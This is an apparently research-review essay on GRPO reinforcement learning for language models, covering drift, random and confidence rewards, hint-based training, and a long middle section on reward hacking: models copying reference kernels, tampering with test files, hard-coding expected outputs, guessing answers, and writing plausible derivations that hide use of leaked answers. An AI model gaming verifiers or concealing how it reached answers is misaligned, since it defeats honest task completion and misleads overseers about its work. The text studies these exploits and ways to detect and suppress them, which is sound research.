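The derivation of the advantages shows that a group with no successes gives no reward gradient. Such a group therefore cannot strengthen the model's most common wrong answer, although Yang suggests that it does. DeepScaleR's locked problems were not in its training data, so updates on other problems must have moved the model towards its wrong answers, which makes locking a case of drift.

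### Rewards from the model's own confidence

If sharpening can raise accuracy by itself, training should sometimes help even when the reward contains no information about correctness. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one mathematics problem at a time, rewarding answers to which the model itself assigned high probability. On 22 of 25 problems, training only raised the probability of the answer the model already favored, whether right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

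They then took six other problems on which the model's most confident answer was mostly wrong, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Training mostly reinforced the errors, but two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right.

Those two test problems had also become correct earlier, when the model trained on them directly. On both, the model's most confident answer was already usually right. The base model was counted as wrong on them because it failed under greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, but it could already sample correct solutions. Training on the six problems made the model more decisive in general, which was enough to make its greedy answers to these two problems correct.

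A larger test had a similar result. He, Zuo and colleagues selected 32 problems where the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong, and rewarded agreement with the majority answer. After the first 100 steps, the rewarded answer was never correct, yet accuracy improved on the competition benchmarks AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

The gains did not last on training sets of 512 or more problems, where each model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more often but got worse. Even with the most stable settings, the method broke down after about 1,000 steps. Some confidence rewards also changed the length and style of answers in ways unrelated to mathematics. Rewarding an answer's total probability led to very short answers, and rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text.

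### Random rewards

A coin toss contains even less information than the model's confidence. If chance decides the rewards, the advantage $A$ is independent of the answer and averages zero. Before clipping has any effect, the expected update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

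Individual updates are not zero, so the model still drifts, but not systematically towards correct answers. In 2025, however, Shao and colleagues reported large gains from training with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gain for Qwen largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

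Shao and colleagues suggested that the clip causes the gains by favouring likely tokens. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the clip's limit at 0.12, but a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. In Qwen, this would strengthen an existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It finds that the clip's bias is too weak to provide a useful signal and mainly makes the model's choices less random. It also reports gains outside the Qwen family and attributes them to model strength, since a strong model gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

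Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which models were given the first 60% of the text of MATH-500 problems and had to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave unstable results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) rewarded incorrect answers and found large gains for Qwen3-8B but none for Llama or OLMo models. It concludes that training activates memorized answers.

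Memorization probably explains much of the original MATH-500 result, but it cannot explain every gain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that how well a model already handles a type of task predicts gains better than memorization does, and identifies tasks that models handle well without having seen the test data. Mao and colleagues also obtained gains on synthetic problems with a version of OLMo-2, a model family that had shown no benefit in the earlier studies.

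The most informative experiment compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more task-focused data. Both learned from the same rollouts with the same random rewards.

| Rollouts written by | Model in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
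| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of rollouts, so the quality of the rewarded answers cannot fully explain the gains. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out abilities that a model has but rarely uses. The average gains support this better than the best runs do, because picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses the correct answers to select the run. We would also expect drift to produce the huge spread between runs.

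Relevant prompts also seem to matter. When Mao and colleagues put an instruction to solve a mathematics problem around the random tokens, the best run reached 68.5%, compared with a maximum of 23% without the instruction.

### Gains and losses together

Drift should leave a mixed record on problems near the limit of a model's ability, because the updates do not favour correct answers on those problems. In the 1,060-problem comparison, Yang's figures imply these numbers of newly solved problems, meaning ones that the base model failed 128 times and the trained model solved at least once:

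| Trained model | Newly solved | Locked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 21 | 22 |

In all four cases, the gains are small, about 1% to 2% of the problems, and only AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained more problems than it lost. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains for each of the eight trained models they studied. Losses also exceeded gains in the tracking of 265 base-unsolved problems and their solved counterparts. Such changes can leave the total the same. On one set of reasoning questions, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its base model each solved 12, but only 10 of those questions were the same.

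Transfer can look very different. In the star-graph experiment, success on the hard graphs rose from zero to 65%. Large gains across a varied set of problems, without matching losses, are therefore hard to attribute to noise or sharpening. They can also occur because the model has learned to finish and box its answers, so lenient regrading is needed first to rule that out.

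## Exploits: passing the verifier without solving the problem

An exploit that works on many problems can also produce large gains without matching losses. Lenient regrading doesn't expose it, because the verifier already accepts the answers. The model is most likely to learn exploits on prompts where every honest attempt fails, because only exploits earn reward there.

### Which kind of success comes first

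So far $p$ has covered every way of passing the verifier. In this section, let $p$ be only the probability that a rollout solves the problem honestly, and let $h$ be the probability that it passes by an exploit. The total success rate is then $p+h$. The first pass comes after some number $k$ of failures, so the probability that it is an exploit is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-p-h)^k\, h = \frac{h}{h+p}$$

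For an exploit that the model samples once in 1,000 rollouts, this gives:

| Honest success rate $p$ | First pass is an exploit | Average rollouts until the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 909 |
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 |

The exploit is equally common in every row. The model has typically earned about 300 rewards for real solutions on the easiest prompt before the exploit first appears there, but it has usually earned none on the hardest prompts before the exploit appears on them.

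The last row describes problems that nobody can solve honestly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) creates this situation on purpose, by training a model with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests are wrong. A correct program fails such tests, so any pass must be an exploit. It can also happen by accident. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains models for competitive programming on synthetic problems, reports an error rate of 5.27% per test. If a program had to pass ten such tests and the errors were independent, about 42% of problems would contain at least one wrong test. (*X-Coder* rewards the fraction of tests passed, so a single wrong test does less damage.)

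GRPO also reinforces an exploit more strongly on a hard prompt. If the exploit is the only success in a group of 8, it gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx +2.65$, the largest possible for that group size. On a prompt with $p = 0.3$, an exploit typically shares its group with about two correct solutions. All three then get +1.29, so the update reinforces the correct solutions along with the exploit.

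A small model shows how this competition develops. Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt: an honest solution, an exploit and a wrong answer. Each has its own parameter, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the parameters. The gradient of the expected reward is $p(1-p-h)$ for the honest solution's parameter and $h(1-p-h)$ for the exploit's. The logarithm of the ratio $h/p$ equals the difference between the two parameters, so under gradient ascent it changes at a rate proportional to

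$$(h-p)(1-p-h)$$

On average, whichever starts out more common, the exploit or the honest solution, increases its lead. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed but not the direction. With $h = 0.001$, the tipping point is therefore an honest success rate of one in a thousand. Because GRPO samples only a few rollouts at a time, chance can decide the outcome when the two rates are close.

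### Copied kernels

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) describes this mechanism in a practical training project that used GRPO to train models to write CUDA kernels, small programs for NVIDIA graphics processors. Each task included a working PyTorch reference implementation and asked for a kernel that computes the same result faster. The verifier compared the two programs' outputs on random inputs. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference.

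This scoring rule encourages copying the reference. A copy is always correct and runs at the reference's speed, so it scores about 1.3 if the checks miss it. A correct kernel that doesn't copy the reference but runs at half its speed scores only 0.8.

In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel, and it failed to learn the task. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model cannot write correct kernels, the copies are probably the only answers with a positive reward, and normalizing the advantages then reinforces them disproportionately. Their explanation matches the arithmetic above, but they do not report a test of it, such as a run without the normalization.

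In response, they first switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B. Before any training on kernels, it produced a correct kernel for 56% of 100 test tasks, given 16 attempts per task with up to eight rounds of revision each. A stronger model raises $p$. If $p$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 while $h$ stays at 0.001, the chance that the first success is an exploit falls from 91% to 1%.

On tasks that combine several operations, the stronger model still avoided the hard part by rewriting only the simple operations and leaving the compute-heavy ones, which were the ones worth speeding up, to the library. Baronio and colleagues then lowered $h$, rather than raising $p$, by tightening the format check so that any answer using the library's own operations scored 0.

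The final model produced a correct kernel for 82% of the test tasks, and its kernels' average speed relative to the reference rose from 0.53 to 1.10. The model also trained on several rounds of revision per task, so the gain did not come only from the stronger start and the stricter check. When Baronio and colleagues gave partial credit to kernels that only compiled or ran, the model produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

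### How exploits spread between prompts

The model can start earning rewards on a hard prompt through an exploit it first found on another prompt. In the formula for how an update on one prompt changes the success rate on another, the effect depends on how similar the gradients of the two prompts' passing answers are. An exploit of the verifier can be nearly the same text on every problem, whereas genuine solutions usually have to differ, so reinforcing an exploit on one prompt should make it more likely on many others.

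Sharing also makes discovery much faster. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 prompts with $p = 0$ and $h = 0.001$, and the model gets 8 rollouts on each. Any one prompt has a 0.8% chance of a pass, but across the set the model will find the exploit 8 times on average, and the chance that it never does is only 0.03%. If the updates on those few successes make the exploit common everywhere, most prompts will get their first reward because the model found the exploit on another prompt. Their success rates can then jump from zero within a few steps.

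*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this process in 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems whose verifiers had known loopholes. Its simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other answer for each prompt, and lets the rewards on one prompt change these probabilities on all the others.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when exploits would make up half of all rollouts in new runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. Its estimate of the typical step was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same configuration. This accuracy supports the simulator as a whole but doesn't separately test the part that links prompts.

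The exploit that comes to dominate training need not be the most common one at the start. In one of their environments, faulty programs that happened to pass a few example tests were fairly common at first, while programs that plainly hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer. Hard-coding still became dominant, probably because each faulty program is specific to its problem, while the model can hard-code outputs for many problems.

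### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) measures how exploits emerge and spread. The task is a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. The model submits both its solution and the test file, so it can earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. A separate check, not used in training, records whether the model really solved the puzzle.

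Only two of eight models trained with GRPO alone learned to exploit the tests. The other six got better at the puzzle. A loophole in the tests doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to exploit it, because the model also has to sample the exploit and may find honest solutions more often.

Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not learned to cheat and first fine-tuned them on 15,599 worked examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed the tests, as is common practice. Fewer than 200 of the examples, about 1.2%, were exploits, which o4-mini sometimes wrote when it could not find a solution.

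After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during GRPO, several learned the exploit, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on more than 96% of test puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from its fine-tuning examples and repeated the training, its cheating rate stayed near zero. The exploit examples had apparently raised $h$ just enough for GRPO to find and amplify the exploit. Models differed widely, though, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after the contaminated fine-tuning.

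In the two models that learned to cheat from GRPO alone, exploits rose sharply when honest performance stopped improving. The puzzles still unsolved by then were mostly ones the model couldn't do, so exploits competed with few honest solutions. In the fine-tuned models, honest performance dropped as cheating rose, so exploits also displaced solutions the model could already find.

In example answers, the models try several honest combinations, fail, and only then cheat. This suggests that $h$ is higher where honest attempts fail. If so, exploits have an even greater advantage on hard prompts than in the table above, which holds $h$ constant.

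The exploits also carried over to programming problems outside the training set. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and had another language model judge whether each program that passed them was written to fit those tests. The figures below give the share of passing programs judged to be written this way.

| Model after GRPO | Exploits on HumanEval | Exploits on LeetCode problems |
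|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

HumanEval is the set of problems that came with the Codex paper. Before any training, the two Qwen2.5 models had exploit rates of 3% to 4% on it. The models had earned no rewards on these problems, so the increase is transfer, though part of it came from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to tamper with the checking code on the puzzles, but its exploits on HumanEval were programs that fitted only the visible tests. A general tendency to aim for a pass seems to have carried over.

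Exploit rates are lower on LeetCode than on HumanEval, even though the LeetCode problems are harder. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that harder problems make exploits harder to carry out too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced about 0.61 exploits for every other passing program on HumanEval, but only 0.16 on LeetCode. If other passing programs are rarer on LeetCode, as we would expect from its difficulty, then exploits must be rarer by an even larger factor. So a falling $p$ raises the share of exploits only if $h$ does not fall faster.

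### Harder tasks and hacking rates

Other experiments mostly find more exploits on harder tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games and automatically recorded whether a model used them. They tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each at five difficulty levels. For most models and games, the share of attempts in which the model used a loophole rose steadily with difficulty.

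The experiment tested finished models without training them further, so it shows that models turn to loopholes more often when a task is hard, but not that GRPO would reinforce them. Each model played each game only 10 times at each level, so a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The count also includes any game in which the model opened a file containing the solution, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do so out of curiosity. Longer games may also leave more time to come across a loophole, which could matter for the Tower of Hanoi, where harder games have more disks, but not for Wordle, where they allow fewer guesses.

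Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a similar pattern during training. Without monitoring, every run on a hard set of coding problems learned to exploit the tests. On an easy set, 60% of runs did, and they learned to do so about 70 steps later on average.

Difficulty also increases a less blatant kind of exploit. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) asked models to work out a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from examples. Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed the right label for each example instead, which satisfied the verifier without stating any rule. They did this more on more complex tasks, and models without such training never did. In controlled training runs, a verifier that checked only the labels produced this behaviour, while a stricter one that accepted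 only answers that still worked on an equivalent version of the task eliminated it.

If exploits are more common where honest solutions are rare, they should also make up a larger share of newly earned rewards than of all rewards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds this in several settings with tasks that combine images and text. Exploits were more common among samples where reinforcement learning raised the reward above that of the fine-tuned starting model than among samples overall.

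Only successful exploits count towards $h$, not failed attempts. *X-Coder* reports a manual check of 700 rollouts from its trained model on benchmark problems. Sixty contained an apparent exploit, mostly hard-coded sample outputs, but 59 of those failed every hidden test. The remaining one passed because it also contained a correct algorithm. With good hidden tests, $h$ can be close to zero even if the model often attempts exploits.

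In the same counts, 44% of the 134 failed rollouts contained an exploit, compared with 0.2% of the 566 that passed. Hard-coding itself makes a program fail, which explains part of the difference, but the model may also have resorted to hard-coding when it could not solve the problem.

### Why the starting rate is a poor predictor

Deng and colleagues found that some models with a higher initial hacking rate took substantially longer to reach the point where half of all rollouts were exploits. The timing also varied between runs from the same starting model, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. It varied even when runs were repeated with identical settings.

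This is consistent with the formula $h/(h+p)$, which gives the probability that an exploit comes first on a single prompt. A hacking rate averaged over all prompts doesn't show how often the model succeeds honestly on each one, or whether its exploits carry over to other prompts. Two models with the same average can therefore develop very differently.

The exploit tended to take over sooner with more rollouts per prompt. With $h = 0.001$, a group of 16 contains an exploit 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 contains one 6.2% of the time. Larger groups are an obvious remedy for all-fail groups, but if the verifier has a loophole, exploits also appear sooner.

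Exploits took over earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few honest successes compete with the exploits. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduce hacking. The two findings are compatible, because easy problems may protect the model only while it trains on them alongside hard ones.

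Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orders that they expected to delay the takeover. In real runs, the takeover came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. The model's honest accuracy before the takeover was also slightly higher.

### Guesses and memorized answers

A model can pass the verifier without any obvious cheating, most simply by a lucky guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniformly random guess is right once in 1,000 attempts, which is the exploit rate in the table above. If the model honestly solves an AIME problem once in 10,000 attempts, the first reward would come from a guess about ten times out of eleven.

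Guessing succeeds far more often when there are few options. At least one of eight random guesses is right 83% of the time with five choices, and 99.6% of the time on a true-or-false question. These prompts rarely produce an all-fail group, even if the model guesses at random.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied this loophole on multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test. Accuracy on the training questions rose sharply, but accuracy on 230 test questions barely changed, going from 45.6% at an intermediate checkpoint to 44.3% at the end of training, a difference of three questions.

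They then returned to the intermediate checkpoint, used the gradients of its correct answers to filter out those that seemed to be guesses, and fine-tuned it on the rest. Test accuracy rose to 53.5%, compared with 48.3% after fine-tuning on a random selection of correct answers. The gap is only 12 questions, but it suggests that rewarded guesses had been diluting the useful examples.

Repeated training can turn a guess into a memorized answer. If the model guesses without regard to its reasoning, the reward is unrelated to that reasoning but always goes to the same final answer. Over many visits to the prompt, GRPO can therefore teach the model to give that answer. The success rate then approaches 1, although the model would fail if the numbers in the problem changed.

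This may explain why Chen, He and Zhao saw reward on some unlearnable problems jump late in training while validation performance fell, as mentioned in the section on transfer. When they trained a model only on the unlearnable problems and on variants and subproblems of them, reward on the originals began to improve slightly after 60 steps, but by then validation pass@16 had been falling for about 40 steps. They conclude that this improvement was probably overfitting. In both cases the training reward rose without any sign of greater ability, although neither involved tampering with the verifier.

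### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. Chen, He and Zhao give an example in which the problem asks for the volume of the region where $|x+y+z|+|x+y-z| \le 8$ and no coordinate is negative. The model described the region as a flat square, with negative coordinates at two of its corners, and calculated its area as 256. It then multiplied this by one eighth, for no valid reason, and got the correct answer, 32.

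To see how common such reasoning is, they had GPT-5-mini rate correct answers to 100 problems of each type on a scale from 0 to 5. Answers to unlearnable problems scored lowest from the start. During training, the reasoning improved considerably on learnable problems but stayed poor on many unlearnable ones.

Reading a model's reasoning does not always reveal an exploit. Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems whose correct answers were disguised as problem numbers. The model learned to use these numbers while writing plausible derivations that never mentioned them. To detect this, the researchers replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one. They counted an exploit when the model answered correctly with the correct hint but incorrectly with the false one. By this test, the model solved 5.7% of the problems without relying on the hint, compared with 48.4% for a model trained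 on the same problems without hints.

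## Training methods that supply the missing signal

In plain GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1, a group where every rollout fails gives no reward gradient. The argument that a first success must come from somewhere else relies on this. Many training methods are designed to provide a signal in such cases by penalizing failures directly, giving partial credit, or showing the model part of a solution. Each of these can raise the success rate on a prompt before any rollout on that prompt has passed.

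### Penalizing every failure

The simplest change is to give each failure a reward of −1 and not subtract the group mean. Every rollout in an all-fail group then has an advantage of −1, and the update makes all of them less likely. But on average, very little of the probability they lose goes to correct answers.

As the argument for baselines showed, the mean score over all possible answers is zero. Splitting that mean into correct and wrong answers gives

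$$p\,\bar s_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,\bar s_{\text{wrong}} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\bar s_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\bar s_{\text{correct}}$$

The rollouts in an all-fail group are random draws from the wrong answers, so penalizing them moves the model by $-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ on average. This pushes up correct answers, but only with weight $p/(1-p)$, which is 0.11 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.001$. If $p = 0$, the average update is zero.

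At $p = 0.001$, 999 penalized failures have the same effect on average as one success with an advantage of +1. The model also produces about 999 failures for each success, so failures and successes contribute equally in the long run. But the contribution from failures is much noisier, because each penalized answer causes a full-sized update, and most of the probability it loses goes to other likely answers, which are usually wrong too.

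So a prompt's own failures can raise its success rate by elimination, a source of new successes that plain GRPO lacks. The effect should be weak on very hard prompts.

### Training on problems with no success in eight attempts

Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's level by training only on all-fail problems. This run never reinforced a correct answer, because a problem contributed nothing to the update if any of its rollouts passed. Training only on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the number of successes.

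This is compatible with the derivation, because most of these problems probably had success rates well above zero. The training problems came from MATH. On MATH-500, a test set from the same collection, Chen and colleagues report a base-model pass@8 of 88.2% and a pass@256 of 96.2%. The base model should therefore fail all eight attempts on about 12% of problems, but all 256 attempts on only about 4%, so it could solve roughly two-thirds of the all-fail problems within 256 attempts. These problems dominate the average update, since a problem with a success rate of $p = 0.05$ gets about 50 times the weight of one with $p = 0.001$.

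Pass@256 is sensitive to small changes in low success rates. If a problem's success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, pass@1 rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but pass@256 rises from 23% to 40%. Weak updates that carry over to benchmark problems can therefore visibly raise pass@256.

Greater variety in the answers might also explain part of the result. Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and a model often does better over many attempts at a higher temperature. If training made the model's choices more random, pass@256 could rise without the model learning anything new. Testing the base model at several temperatures would check this. Chen and colleagues also ran each method only once.

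They then developed a method that weights a problem with no successes about three times as heavily as one with a single success, and gives no weight to problems with four or more. Its pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks, while GRPO's fell on all of them. On AIME 2025, the method's pass@256 rose by 10 points, or 3 problems out of 30.

### Weighting failures by confidence or entropy

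Other methods vary the penalty within an all-fail group. The best known is RL-ZVP, from *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, ICLR 2026). "ZVP" stands for zero-variance prompts, those whose rollouts all get the same reward. RL-ZVP needs no teacher. It sets each token's advantage from the model's entropy at that point, as *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. Tokens where the model was less certain get higher advantages. A related method, LENS, penalizes a wrong answer more when the model was more confident in it.

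With unequal penalties, the pushes no longer cancel at $p = 0$, but their average direction still contains no information about the correct answer. Suppose the penalty grows with the logarithm of the answer's probability. On a prompt that the model cannot solve, the average update is then

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta H$$

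where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers. This is the same as an entropy bonus. It may uncover a correct answer by making the model try more things, so the new origin is wider search.

Wider search alone seems to help little on very hard problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had failed 128 times each. An entropy bonus left about as many problems unsolved as plain training did, while the model's token choices became increasingly random. RL-ZVP works differently, so this result does not show whether RL-ZVP helps.

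Direct evidence on RL-ZVP is limited. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models only on groups with identical rewards. RL-ZVP averaged 61.3% over seven benchmarks, and the paper's own method, which estimates how likely each token is to be correct, did 3.2% better on average. The groups included both all-pass and all-fail ones, so the comparison does not show how well either method learns from all-fail groups alone.

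### Partial credit

With partial credit, rewards can differ even when no rollout solves the problem. Suppose a program must pass ten tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. If seven rollouts pass three tests each and one passes five, the best program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. These are the same advantages they would get if one program had solved the problem and the rest had scored zero.

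Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. One part, based on the 2010 puzzle game Manufactoria, uses a programming language they invented for the study. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept a tape of coloured symbols if the tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

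The model was trained with GRPO on 742 puzzles, using 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. When it was rewarded only for passing every test, it made no progress. When it was rewarded for the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

The third approach was to train with partial credit for about 100 steps and then switch to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved all 100 test puzzles.

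Some groups may have included a success even during the long plateau. Each step had 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.01% would give one success about every 13 steps. Partial credit probably made complete solutions just common enough to appear occasionally. GRPO could then reinforce them, and because the puzzles in a family share a strategy, a success on one could help with the others.

The sudden rise can also happen without a sudden discovery. In the earlier model with one parameter and two answers, the success rate $p$ increases under plain gradient ascent at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about as long as going from 0.2% to 90%. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the curve less extreme but keeps its general shape.

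The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family. But on PREPEND, a harder set of puzzles, partial credit slightly raised the share of tests passed without producing any complete solutions. Partial credit helps only if programs that pass more tests are also closer to passing all of them. That condition did not hold when Baronio and colleagues gave credit for kernels that merely compiled.

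Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau by saving successful rollouts and adding as many as three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The sudden rise came earlier, but the model then converged more slowly. This *replay* cannot produce a first success, but a correct answer from an earlier version of the model can give a gradient in a group whose new rollouts all failed.

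### Hints that make a problem solvable

Adding a hint to the prompt lets the model sometimes succeed, which gives GRPO a difference in reward to learn from. POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) uses the beginning of a human-written solution as the hint. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest of several prefixes that let the base model succeed at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of prompts with and without hints. It learned only from its own continuations and was not trained on the text of the hint.

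They tested the trained models without hints on the 256 hard training problems and on HMMT 2025, a student mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| GRPO on bare prompts | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| GRPO on bare and hinted prompts (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the full written solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

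The base model had failed each hard problem 128 times during selection, yet it solved some of them on the retest. GRPO without hints then raised pass@1 to 13.6%, so most of the pass@1 gain did not require hints. The hints contributed more at pass@16, where they accounted for about 10 of the 35 points gained.

These are training problems, so memorized answers could explain some of the improvement, but the gain on HMMT suggests that the model also learned something more general from practicing with hints. Mixing in easier problems without hints cut pass@16 on the hard set to 23.8%, although easier problems had helped with the star graphs.

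### From the hinted prompt to the bare one

A model that solves a problem with a hint must still transfer that skill to the original prompt, which has no hint.

Qu and colleagues explain this by dividing a solution into reaching a useful intermediate point and finishing from there. Suppose the model reaches that point unaided 1% of the time and finishes from it 1% of the time. It then solves the problem without hints once in 10,000 attempts. If practice with hints raises the finishing rate to 50%, it does so once in 200 attempts, often enough for GRPO to find and reinforce the complete solution.

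This works only if the model's unaided attempts pass through situations similar to those in hinted practice. Qu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models create this overlap by revisiting earlier steps, including those in the hint. They tested this by telling the model to continue from the hint without repeating or paraphrasing it. Success with hints improved, but pass@32 on the prompts without hints was lower than with the normal instruction. This supports their explanation, though the new instruction may have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

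Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization, which Phan and colleagues published in October 2026, trains the model on the bare prompt. The model first attempts each problem without help. If every rollout fails, the model sees a little more of a reference solution on the next pass through the data, and after any success it sees less. When a hinted answer scores higher than all the unaided ones, the method fine-tunes the model to produce that answer from the bare prompt.

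Phan and colleagues calculate how often this finds an answer to learn from after all unaided rollouts have failed. With $K$ unaided and $K_g$ hinted rollouts, and a hinted success rate of $s$, the probability is

$$(1-p)^K\big[1-(1-s)^{K_g}\big]$$

With $p = 0.001$, $s = 0.2$ and four rollouts of each kind, the chance of at least one success is 59%, compared with 0.8% for eight unaided rollouts.

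They also ran a simulation in which each hard problem requires four difficult decisions and the same kinds of decision recur across problems. They made the reference solutions wrong for three of the eight difficult kinds of decision. On new hard problems without hints, plain GRPO scored 0.0%, direct training on the flawed references scored 12.8%, and their method scored 99.5%. Their method accepted only 7.4 hinted answers per run on average, so most of the improvement must have come from transfer between problems.

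When the simulated model always saw the full solution during training, it could copy the answer, and its accuracy without the hint fell to 1%, which is chance level. In a run with a real model, full hints also led to high training reward, very short answers and poor results on prompts without hints. Reward on hinted prompts is therefore not evidence that the model can solve the original problem.

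The help can be a rewritten instruction instead of a solution. In *P²O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the instructions for problems with at most one success in six attempts, then trained on the resulting answers paired with the original prompts. With 5,000 training problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 63.0% on six benchmarks when a copy of it from before the training run wrote the instructions. GRPO scored between 54.7% and 54.9% with 6, 8 or 12 rollouts per prompt, so increasing the group size within that range did not produce the same gain.

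In *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use failed attempts to produce a training signal. One copy of the model sees the attempt and the reference answer, and predicts the pitfalls of the task. The model being trained learns to make similar predictions from the task alone. In a setting where every attempt failed in 98% of groups, ordinary training ended with a success rate of 0.0%, and adding these predictions raised it to 60.6%. The model never trains on a worked solution, but the method still depends on outside help because it uses the reference answer.

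### A few teacher solutions before reinforcement learning

Boundary-aware curriculum training, which Cai and colleagues introduced in June 2026, adds worked solutions by a stronger model. They first sample up to 256 answers per problem to find where the current model's ability ends. The stronger model then writes solutions to 10 problems that the current model solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it fails to solve in 256. After brief fine-tuning on these solutions, the current model trains with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The cycle runs three times.

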